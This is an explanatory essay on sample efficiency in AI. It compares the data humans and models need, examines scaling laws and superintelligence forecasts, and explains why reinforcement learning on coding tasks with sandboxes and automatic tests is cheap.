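# Sample efficiency and superintelligence: why AI learns programming faster than physical and social tasks

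## What sample efficiency means and why forecasters care about it

Sample efficiency measures how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Machine learning researchers apply the concept to computer programs, but it also applies to people. If two student drivers start with the same knowledge and pass the same test, the one who practiced for fewer hours is more sample-efficient. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

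Forecasters care about sample efficiency because today's AI systems need far more data than people do, yet have become very good at programming, where practice costs little and a computer can check the results. Many forecasts of superintelligence start from that success. Whether AI can repeat it in fields where practice is slow and expensive depends largely on how many samples a learner needs.

### Counting samples

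A sample is one unit of experience to learn from, such as a token of text (a word or part of one), an attempt at a task or an hour of practice. A sample efficiency figure is useless without both the unit and the learner's starting point. Patel puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours, but the teenager has already spent some sixteen years seeing, moving and judging distances.

The mathematical theory of learning has a stricter cousin of the idea, sample complexity: the number of samples a learner needs to reach an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. It belongs to the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The setting, as *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) lays it out, resembles a game. An adversary picks a hidden rule for labelling items and a hidden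 distribution from which the items come. The learner draws n labelled items and answers with a rule of its own. The error is the chance that this rule mislabels a fresh item from the same distribution, and δ is the chance of a draw so unlucky that the learner misses its target. The guarantee must hold whatever the adversary picked:

Pr[error < ε] ≥ 1 − δ, for every hidden rule and every distribution.

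When the learner chooses from a finite list C of candidate rules and the right rule is on the list, the class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give a number of samples m that suffices:

m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|C|/δ)

If a spam filter has to choose among a million candidate rules and reach at most 5% error with 99% confidence, the formula gives 369 labelled emails. Halving the permitted error doubles the requirement, to 737. Cutting the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, with the error still at 5%, raises the number only from 369 to 415. If the filter's designer can rule out all but a thousand of the candidates beforehand, 231 emails are enough. That prior knowledge corresponds to the teenager's sixteen years. For infinite families of rules, ln|C| is replaced by the VC dimension d, the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination.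 Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) proves that on the order of (1/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)) samples then suffice.

The guarantee holds only if the distribution stays the same in training and in later use, so it doesn't cover a learner that practises in one setting and performs in another. This is why real samples matter, meaning samples from the setting where the learner will use the skill rather than from a simulation or a model's own output.

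### Number, cost and computing

The formula leaves out the sample cost, which is the time and money needed to obtain each sample. This cost varies enormously between fields. An attempt at a programming exercise may take a few minutes of computer time, while an attempt to improve a wheat variety requires a field and a growing season.

The computing a developer uses for each sample is a separate quantity, and people often mistake reductions in computing for reductions in data. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic efficiency as the amount of computing needed to reach a given performance. It cites estimates that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, has fallen about threefold a year. A developer can make that gain while training on the same pictures. Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training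 has improved much over the last few years. He credits most of the recent progress to more and better data, and to the computing used to produce it.

A simple relation ties the number of samples to the calendar:

learning time = samples needed × time per sample ÷ number of parallel learners

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skill takes a million attempts to learn. If each attempt is a ten-minute programming task and a thousand copies of the system practise at once, learning it takes about a week. If each attempt is a business launch that needs six months to show whether it works, the same thousand copies need 500 years. A hundred times as many copies would reduce this to five years, provided the economy had room for a hundred thousand launches at a time. A system that needed only a thousand attempts would finish in six months with the original thousand copies.

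Dividing by the number of parallel learners assumes that they can pool what they learn. Copies of one AI system can do this better than people can. As Genewein and colleagues point out, identical copies can share the raw adjustments that training makes, while a thousand apprentice carpenters cannot merge their memories. The relation also somewhat underestimates learning time. In practice, learning happens in rounds of attempts, each building on the last, so the total time can never be less than the number of rounds times the length of one attempt. Faster computers don't shorten every attempt, either. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the limits even on a superintelligence, because experiments on organisms, economies or societies take as long as they do in the real world unless someone can simulate them precisely enough.

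### How current models learn

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of human-written text. A person could do something similar by reading with a card over the next word, guessing it, and then moving the card.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks many times, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, recorded so that the developer can score it and train on it. The verifier determines whether the attempt succeeded. For a computer program, it can be a suite of automatic tests. When developers use this kind of verifier, they call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

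Patel describes the process as a way of manufacturing data. The developer has the model make many attempts at a task, uses the verifier to select the good ones, and trains the model to predict those. He reports that one common training method, GRPO, uses hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. A model that solves a task only once in a thousand attempts produces few usable examples, and a model that never solves it produces none. Patel says this is why developers also buy many worked examples from human experts in each field.

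The parameters of current models stay fixed after training. A model can still adapt during a session to a document or corrections that the user supplies, which is called in-context learning. But it does not carry what it learned into the next session.

A model's sample efficiency can therefore be very different in training and within a session. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that what a model learns in a session is wasted unless it is incorporated into the parameters. He is responding to the argument that only sample efficiency within a session matters, because developers train a model once and use it in billions of sessions, and models have clearly become better at working things out within a session.

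A trained model is also different from the learning algorithm that produced it, though the two are easy to confuse. A graduate of a baking school can't repair a gearbox, but the school's method of demonstrations and supervised practice might also train good mechanics. Similarly, Google DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm to produce superhuman players of chess, shogi and Go, though a network trained on chess is no use at Go.

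Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, raise the possibility that data efficiency depends more on the architecture and the reinforcement-learning algorithm than on the trained model or its practice tasks. If so, more practice would give a model new skills without making it learn faster, and researchers would have to invent a better algorithm. People who are optimistic about in-context learning expect instead that enough varied practice will teach a model to learn.

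### Two definitions of superintelligence

How much an AI must learn to become superintelligent depends on how superintelligence is defined. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, briefly defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its longer definition requires the gap between an ASI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Kokotajlo and Lifland had used the same measure for AI researchers, with the gaps on a logarithmic scale. If that scale also applies to ASI, and the best professional in a field is worth four median ones (two doublings), then an ASI is four doublings above the best professional and worth sixteen of them.

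Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with organisations instead of individuals. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI has to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Superhuman skill in one domain is not enough, which excludes AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold.

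Both definitions centre on cognitive work. The DeepMind report's definition mentions all domains of human activity, but a footnote excludes forecasts of progress in general robotics from the report's scope. Neither definition therefore requires robots that can do household tasks such as folding laundry. Some of the difficulty remains, because cognitive tasks can also require practice in the world. Patel's examples are winning court cases, trading at a profit and running an election campaign, where the result of an attempt may take months or years to arrive.

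### From automated coding to every field

Many forecasts follow the same sequence, starting with an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to keep its human software engineers instead. Next comes the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such researchers might then set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research through better software alone and each generation helps build the next. The sequence continues with AI that matches the top experts in virtually every cognitive field, and then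 ASI.

Forecasters no longer see the early stages as remote. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. It was still the main reason Lifland and his co-authors brought their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027.

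The final stage, from AI research to everything else, has had much less attention. The AI Futures Project's model, as the group described it in December 2025, mainly forecasts how AI progresses at AI research, and the group calculated general capabilities only "very roughly". The group did not model data shortages, implicitly assuming that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, guessed that including data would lengthen his forecast a bit, at least where synthetic data, which AI systems generate, proves hard to rely on.

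How long that stage takes depends on how much new data each field requires. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' version, in which automated researchers find a learning algorithm about as efficient as a human within months. The algorithm then learns one field after another from mostly synthetic data, with a few real samples to confirm that it works. In the learning-time relation, the number of samples needed falls so far that the time each one takes hardly matters. If each field instead requires a lot of experience that nobody has recorded yet, the automated researchers will still have to wait for real-world results such as harvests and verdicts, however quickly they improve their software.

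## How much more data machines need than people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel compares the language a person takes in while growing up with the text a model trains on. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years contain roughly 100,000 waking hours, so an 18-year-old has taken in about 200 million words. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold".

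For most of that range, the ratio is below a million. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the adult's total, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and reaching a million times would take 200 trillion. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen 3 models and Meta reported 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which puts the ratio near 200,000. Counting the person's words in tokens would lower it a little, because a token is often only part of a word.

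Patel's figure for people is sound but generous. Frank (2023) gives a soft upper bound of about a million words a month for the language people produce around a child. That comes to 60 million words by the age of five and roughly 200 million by twenty, and many people learn to speak and reason from fewer.

The ratio still doesn't measure sample efficiency, because the person and the model end up with different skills. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1,500 times a person's total. The ratio has grown more than a hundredfold since then because text was cheap and training on more of it helped, not because models became a hundred times worse at learning. The models also learned to discuss contract law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no adult can do. A model that only had to match one educated adult might need much less text, though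 nobody knows how much less.

### Evolution as pretraining

Newborns inherit brains that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A common objection to comparing how much data people and models need is that this history is the human equivalent of pretraining, so trillions of training tokens only let a model catch up with what a baby inherits.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. His figure could be even smaller, because the genome has about three billion base pairs, and each is one of four possible letters, so it carries two bits. *Lost in translation* calculates an upper limit of about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes, by assuming, implausibly, that every letter matters to the brain. It conservatively estimates that the brain's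 synapses, the connections between neurons, hold 10¹⁴ bits, at one bit each. The genome could hold less than a ten-thousandth of that.

Evolution therefore can't have passed down a trained human brain connection by connection, though it does this for very small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and as *A critique of pure learning* explains, its wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. In larger brains, the genome instead supplies rules for wiring, which can be short. According to *Constructive connectomics*, a naive list of the connections in a mouse brain would fill about 10 terabytes, but this overestimates the information needed, because such a list could also describe countless wiring patterns that a growing brain would never produce.

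Short rules can also produce skilled behaviour. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how a simple genome can give rise to complex circuits, such as those that let a spider build a web soon after birth. So the size of the genome rules out only the crudest version of the objection, and doesn't settle how much of human learning speed is inherited.

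Patel himself accepts a milder version. He thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define the goals of learning, but that the equivalent of training the parameters still happens within a lifetime. What evolution supplied must also be fairly general, since people can learn tax law and Python, which are too recent for natural selection to have shaped us for them.

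Forecasters could take this as a reason to expect either faster or slower progress. If the inherited part fits into 750 megabytes, AI researchers might find an equivalent without repeating evolution's search. But something short can still be very hard to find, and *A critique of pure learning* describes evolution's search as operating on "countless quadrillions of individuals".

### What children see

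Children also learn by looking, listening and touching, and a count of words leaves all of that out. The AI researcher Yann LeCun put numbers on it in slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard. He multiplied the fibres of the two optic nerves by the data each carries and by the time a four-year-old has been awake:

2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A language model's training text contained 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The four-year-old had taken in 57 times as much data.

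Two of the inputs to LeCun's estimate were too high. A fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 *bits* per second, an eighth of his figure. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports averages of 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of retinal cells in guinea pigs, and only two or three for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light. The two eyes also see largely the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% to the information from the first. With both corrections, the four-year-old has received about 90 terabytes. That is close to the 10¹⁴ bytes (100 terabytes) in LeCun's more recent version of the argument, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He now puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes too, so the child no longer has a large lead.

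By age twelve, a child has received about 300 terabytes of visual data, according to the corrected estimate. A training set of 40 trillion tokens takes up 80 terabytes, or about 20 after ideal compression. The child's total is about 4 times the first figure and 15 times the second.

These factors depend heavily on where along the visual pathway one measures. *The restless brain* gives about 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it through the optic nerves and 10⁴ reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. Over the same twelve years, those rates add up to 250,000, 25 and 0.25 terabytes. Compared with the 80 terabytes of text, the child has received about 3,000 times as much data measured at the retina, but about 300 times less measured at the visual cortex. A consistent comparison would also have to include the images and video that frontier models train on.

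Patel counts tokens rather than bits, and guesses that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of them. Models would still have hundreds or thousands of times as much data. His better argument is that people can become intelligent without most of this sensory data. People who are blind from birth may lack skills tied to sight, but their general intelligence is the same as everyone else's, and deafblind people can also become fully competent adults. If people needed so few words because they can see, blind people should need many more, and there is no sign that they do.

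The argument has limits, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets responses from other people. Estimates of the share of sensory data that comes from senses other than vision range from under 1% to about half, so a blind child may be missing nearly all of the data or only about half. Patel also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is weaker evidence, since he gives no count and signing is itself language. Vision surely matters for physical skills such as catching a ball, but it explains much less about how people learn law or programming from so little text.

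### Video games without familiar cues

An adult who picks up a new game quickly has, like the teenage driver, years of relevant experience. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that experience helps by preventing players from using it. They built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made altered versions with the same layout, goal and shortest route.

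The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. Players had at most 30 minutes.

| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
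| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual cues about objects masked together | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key before the door. When both were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, players moved around almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original. So many players gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

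Dubey and colleagues compared people with a machine on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the reinforcement-learning systems of the time. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key presses. Another forty, who played it with unfamiliar textures, needed 6,500. A learning program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million actions for either version. The unfamiliar textures therefore reduced the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. In further tests, the program did just as well without recognisable objects. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption of visual similarity.

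Prior knowledge therefore explains much of people's speed, making an elevenfold difference in the full game. It may explain more, because players of the hardest version still knew that things fall, that the left arrow means left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had extreme difficulty finishing it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. But 20 minutes of play at the smaller game's pace is about 60,000 key presses, still about 65 times fewer than the program used on an easier task. The experiment can't show how much of this remaining gap comes from knowledge the players still had and how much from better learning.

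AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, is a much larger case from the same period. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in 2019. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes each, these amount to some 18 years of play. AlphaStar then played against versions of itself for 44 days. DeepMind's description of the training permits a rough estimate of how much play that was. Twelve training setups each took in about 25,000 new steps per second, and a step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time:

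12 × 25,000 × 0.37 seconds × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years of play

A professional who has practised for 10,000 hours has just over one year of game time, so AlphaStar had roughly 12,000 times as much. Human recordings gave it a head start over a beginner, though it lacked everything a beginner already knows about maps, armies and opponents. Newer systems such as EfficientZero and Dreamer have learned other games from far less play. But DeepMind had little reason to limit how much AlphaStar played, because it could run many copies of the game at once and collect 13,300 years of experience in a month and a half.

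### Whether bigger models would close the gap

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models need fewer training tokens to reach a given loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse corresponds to a parameter, models might be inefficient simply because they are too small.

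A formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, provides a way to check this. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor on the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained to test their conclusions.

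Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% fewer tokens. The size penalty then shrinks by about α percent of itself and the data penalty grows by about β percent of itself. At the best split, which is called compute-optimal, these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

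Now let the model grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty alone can be as large as both were before, with no change in the loss. If D∞ is the number of tokens that the infinitely large model needs, then:

B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The result depends only on the two exponents, not on A, B or E. With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to about 10.

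The published values were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published equation fitted them poorly. The original team had rounded the equation's constants, and its fitting program had stopped too early. With the new fit, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, the saving is a factor of 7.1. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the corrected equation, an infinitely large model would still need almost 200 billion tokens to match it, nearly a thousand times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

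A brain-sized model would save less data. Making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger, from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion, reduces the data requirement about fourfold under either set of constants. A synapse may well be equivalent to several parameters, but the objection would still fail because even infinitely many parameters save so little data.

Patel's argument assumes that size and data contribute to the loss separately, as they do in the Chinchilla law. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Skaling*. They get better predictions by raising the sum of the size and data penalties to a power, which makes the value of more data depend on the size of the model. Patel's derivation still holds, because two models with equal losses still have equal sums. The exponents that Videau and colleagues estimated give a saving of 7.7 times on one collection of training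 runs and 2.7 times on another, compared with 14 and 8 times when they fitted the ordinary Chinchilla law to the same runs.

The saving is larger for a model that isn't compute-optimal. Developers often train fairly small models on a great deal of text, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected equation gives about a 33-fold saving, but 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times a person's total.

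The extrapolation may also be unreliable, because an infinitely large model trained on little text is far outside the data, and the equation is least accurate in that direction. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, where the losses were unexpectedly high. Those runs don't support the objection, since the large models learned less from their data than the equation predicts. Repeating data might support it, because the Chinchilla law assumes that a model sees each token only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the first repeat as worth almost as much as fresh data, with later repeats adding less and less until they add nothing.

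A more basic problem is that loss doesn't directly measure skill. Language models already predict the next token better than people do, so matching a model's loss is the wrong test of what a person learns from 200 million words. A model might also start learning new skills much faster once its loss falls below some level, which the equation can't capture.

With those reservations, Patel's conclusion is reasonable: size alone won't make models thousands of times more sample-efficient, and people appear to be on a different scaling curve. In the equation, a better learner would have a larger β or a smaller B, both of which depend on the learning algorithm and the quality of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues urged developers of future models and training methods to try to raise the exponents.

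### How large the gap is

The estimates cover an enormous range, mainly because they count different things.

| Unit | Machine | Person | Machine ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, in tokens or words | 10–100 trillion | 200 million | 50,000–500,000 |
| Language, if a compute-optimal model became infinitely large | 1–14 trillion | 200 million | 6,000–70,000 |
| Language and senses, in Patel's tokens | 10–100 trillion | 10–100 billion or more | 100–10,000 |
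| Text against vision up to age 12, in bytes | 80 terabytes | 300 terabytes | about ¼ |
| Small platform game, in actions | 4 million | 3,000 | 1,300 |
| The same game with unfamiliar textures | 4 million | 6,500 | 600 |
| StarCraft II, in years of game time | 13,300 | about 1 | 12,000 |

The machine needs less data than a person only when data is measured in bytes, and that measure counts a byte from a repetitive view of a bedroom wall the same as a byte from a textbook. The two rows for the platform game come closest to a fair comparison, because the people and the program had to complete the same task. But that program started with no knowledge, while today's models start with most of what people have written.

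That head start is why Patel's last argument matters most for forecasts. If the trillions of tokens of pretraining only make up for evolution and childhood, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as quickly as an educated adult. Patel says it doesn't. He points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred different professors to learn a new programming language. Each further skill for a model, he says, takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. The companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year, and they advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings.

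This evidence comes from a market and may exaggerate how many examples models need, since a developer that wants a product to work reliably for millions of customers will buy more than the minimum. Patel doesn't cite a test comparing how many examples a pretrained model and an adult with similar knowledge need to learn the same new skill. The inefficiency he describes also occurs mainly in training, since models can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example within a session. But lasting skills still come from training, where inefficiency does the least harm if practice is easy to supply.

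## Why programming supplies cheap practice

Programming is the field where AI developers can most easily make up for inefficient learning with more practice. A model can attempt the same repair to a program hundreds of times in an afternoon, and a computer can grade every attempt. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks taken from software projects. Many of the tasks turned out to be faulty, so neither score is exact, but working habits have changed too. At Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI systems, engineers now spend most of their time directing coding agents because people write code too slowly.

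### One training cycle

A developer who wants to train a model to fix bugs can take practice tasks from the history of a real project, such as SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A SymPy user once reported that a function for solving equations with remainders missed a solution. It failed to find that 0⁵ leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. The project's maintainers fixed the function and added tests. This bug is now one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark than SWE-Bench Pro.

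*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains models on tasks of this kind. Each task starts from the project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history, as it was just before the fix. An image stores this version and all the other software it needs in a single file. A server uses the image to create a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the model can run commands and edit files.

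The model receives the bug report but not the tests. It reads the code, tries things out, sees the results and makes changes over many turns. Other copies of the model work on the same bug in separate sandboxes, and all these attempts, or rollouts, form a group, often of 16 or 64. When a copy stops, the training program extracts its patch, the list of lines it changed, applies it to a clean copy of the repository in a second sandbox and runs the tests. The tests include some that failed before the maintainers' fix and some that passed both before and after it. A rollout scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

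The training program now has to turn these scores into changes to the model. The method from the previous sections, GRPO, is short for group relative policy optimization, and Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor needed a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt was likely to go. GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group instead. As *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) sets it out, a rollout with score rᵢ in a group of G has the advantage

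Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.87 and the failures get −0.26. Rare successes therefore have a stronger effect. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. The standard deviation is then zero as well, and the version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026) sets a small minimum for it so that the program never divides by zero.

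The parameter update makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The training program doesn't measure which steps mattered, so tokens in a pointless detour on the way to a correct patch get the same advantage as those in the essential line. A rule called clipping limits the size of each update. With a limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 10% to more than 12% in one update doesn't improve the training objective any further.

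Finally, the server deletes both sandboxes, and the next group starts again from the image. In experiments with small models, *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) found that an average attempt took about four and a half minutes and the tests took another 15 seconds.

### What makes an attempt cheap

GRPO's comparison is fair only if all the rollouts in a group start from the same situation. Software can easily be returned to the same starting state, whereas a surgeon can't operate on the same patient sixteen times. Creating a new sandbox is safer than cleaning up an old one, because the usual commands for restoring a repository leave other changes in place, such as newly installed packages. Yan and colleagues report that creating one took a median of 4.1 seconds when the server already had the image and 17.4 seconds when it had to fetch it. Resets still aren't perfect. When Yan and colleagues ran the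 correct patches for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different conditions, 15 sometimes passed and sometimes failed, 11 of them because the sandbox had no internet access.

Copying an image costs almost nothing, so many attempts can run in parallel. In two weeks of October 2026, Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. It later ran nearly 12,000 at once, though these were unusually small. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes added 1.7–4.0% to what Amazon spent on GPUs, the chips that run and train the model.

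The practice environment is also fast. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*'s experiments, the environment took about 0.2 seconds to respond to each of the model's actions. Amazon's sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetimes idle while the model generated its next step. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *LEGO-RL* that setting up sandboxes and running tests usually takes up little of an attempt's time. Faster chips therefore speed up practice at programming, but not at growing wheat. Programmers can also test software without waiting for real time to pass. For example, they can change the date to see what an accounting program does on 29 February, or feed it a year of invoices in a few seconds.

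Mistakes do no harm as long as they stay inside the sandbox. If the model deletes a database, the server throws the sandbox away. But the isolation can fail. In one check at Amazon, all six sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access could reach the internet. The software had labeled the sandboxes as offline without blocking their access, an error that Yan and colleagues have since corrected.

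Checking code is cheap because programmers have already written many of the tests for their own use. Nobody has to pay an expert to read each of the 16 patches, and the tests give a result within seconds or minutes.

Last, the model can practise with the same programming languages, tools and code that programmers use at work, whereas a robot trained in a simulator practises on an imitation of the physical world. Even office work is harder to reproduce than programming, because a developer can't let a model practise in a real company's messages. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that replicas of websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. For Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people in the industry. One put the cost of a faithful copy of the workplace chat program Slack at around $300,000, and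 another complained that many replicas were too buggy to be useful. A coding sandbox does leave out some of a programmer's job, including dealing with colleagues and customers who change their minds about what they want.

### A record of the work itself

Programmers have also published an enormous amount of their work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that this public code is a record of the task itself. A model that predicts the next line of a program is doing part of a programmer's job. For most other fields, the internet mainly offers descriptions, advice and commentary. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a start-up. He compares training on such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

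Reed illustrates how much the record matters by imagining that the internet had never existed. He guesses that AI companies would then need tens of billions of hours of human labour to reach today's coding ability, and he thinks most fields are in that position now. In his experience, Anthropic's model Claude can write persuasively about strategy for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

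Pretraining on the record gives the model a reasonable chance of solving a task before reinforcement learning begins, and the record also supplies the tasks. On GitHub, programmers usually propose a change through a pull request. A good one links to a description of the problem and includes both the solution and tests. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and kept about a million promising ones. For each, an AI agent tried to get the project running and write a verifier that rejected the original code and accepted the fixed version. The team, mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced 807,693 practice environments from more than 52,000 repositories.

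Reed's contrast is partly a matter of degree. Contracts and mathematical proofs are also the work itself rather than commentary on it, and many are public. Repositories mostly preserve finished changes, not the failed attempts or conversations behind them. Code stands out mainly because so much of the record comes with a test. Anyone can download a thousand commercial leases, but there is no program to test which would hold up in a dispute.

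### How little each attempt teaches

All this makes practice cheap, but it doesn't make learning efficient. Information theory sets a limit on what a model can learn from a single pass or fail. If the model solves a task with probability p, the verdict carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is highest when success and failure are equally likely. A model that nearly always fails learns little from failing again.

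| Success rate p | Bits per attempt, at most | Chance of any success in 16 attempts | In 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.6% | 6% |

At a 1% success rate, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success at all, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Developers therefore choose tasks carefully. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

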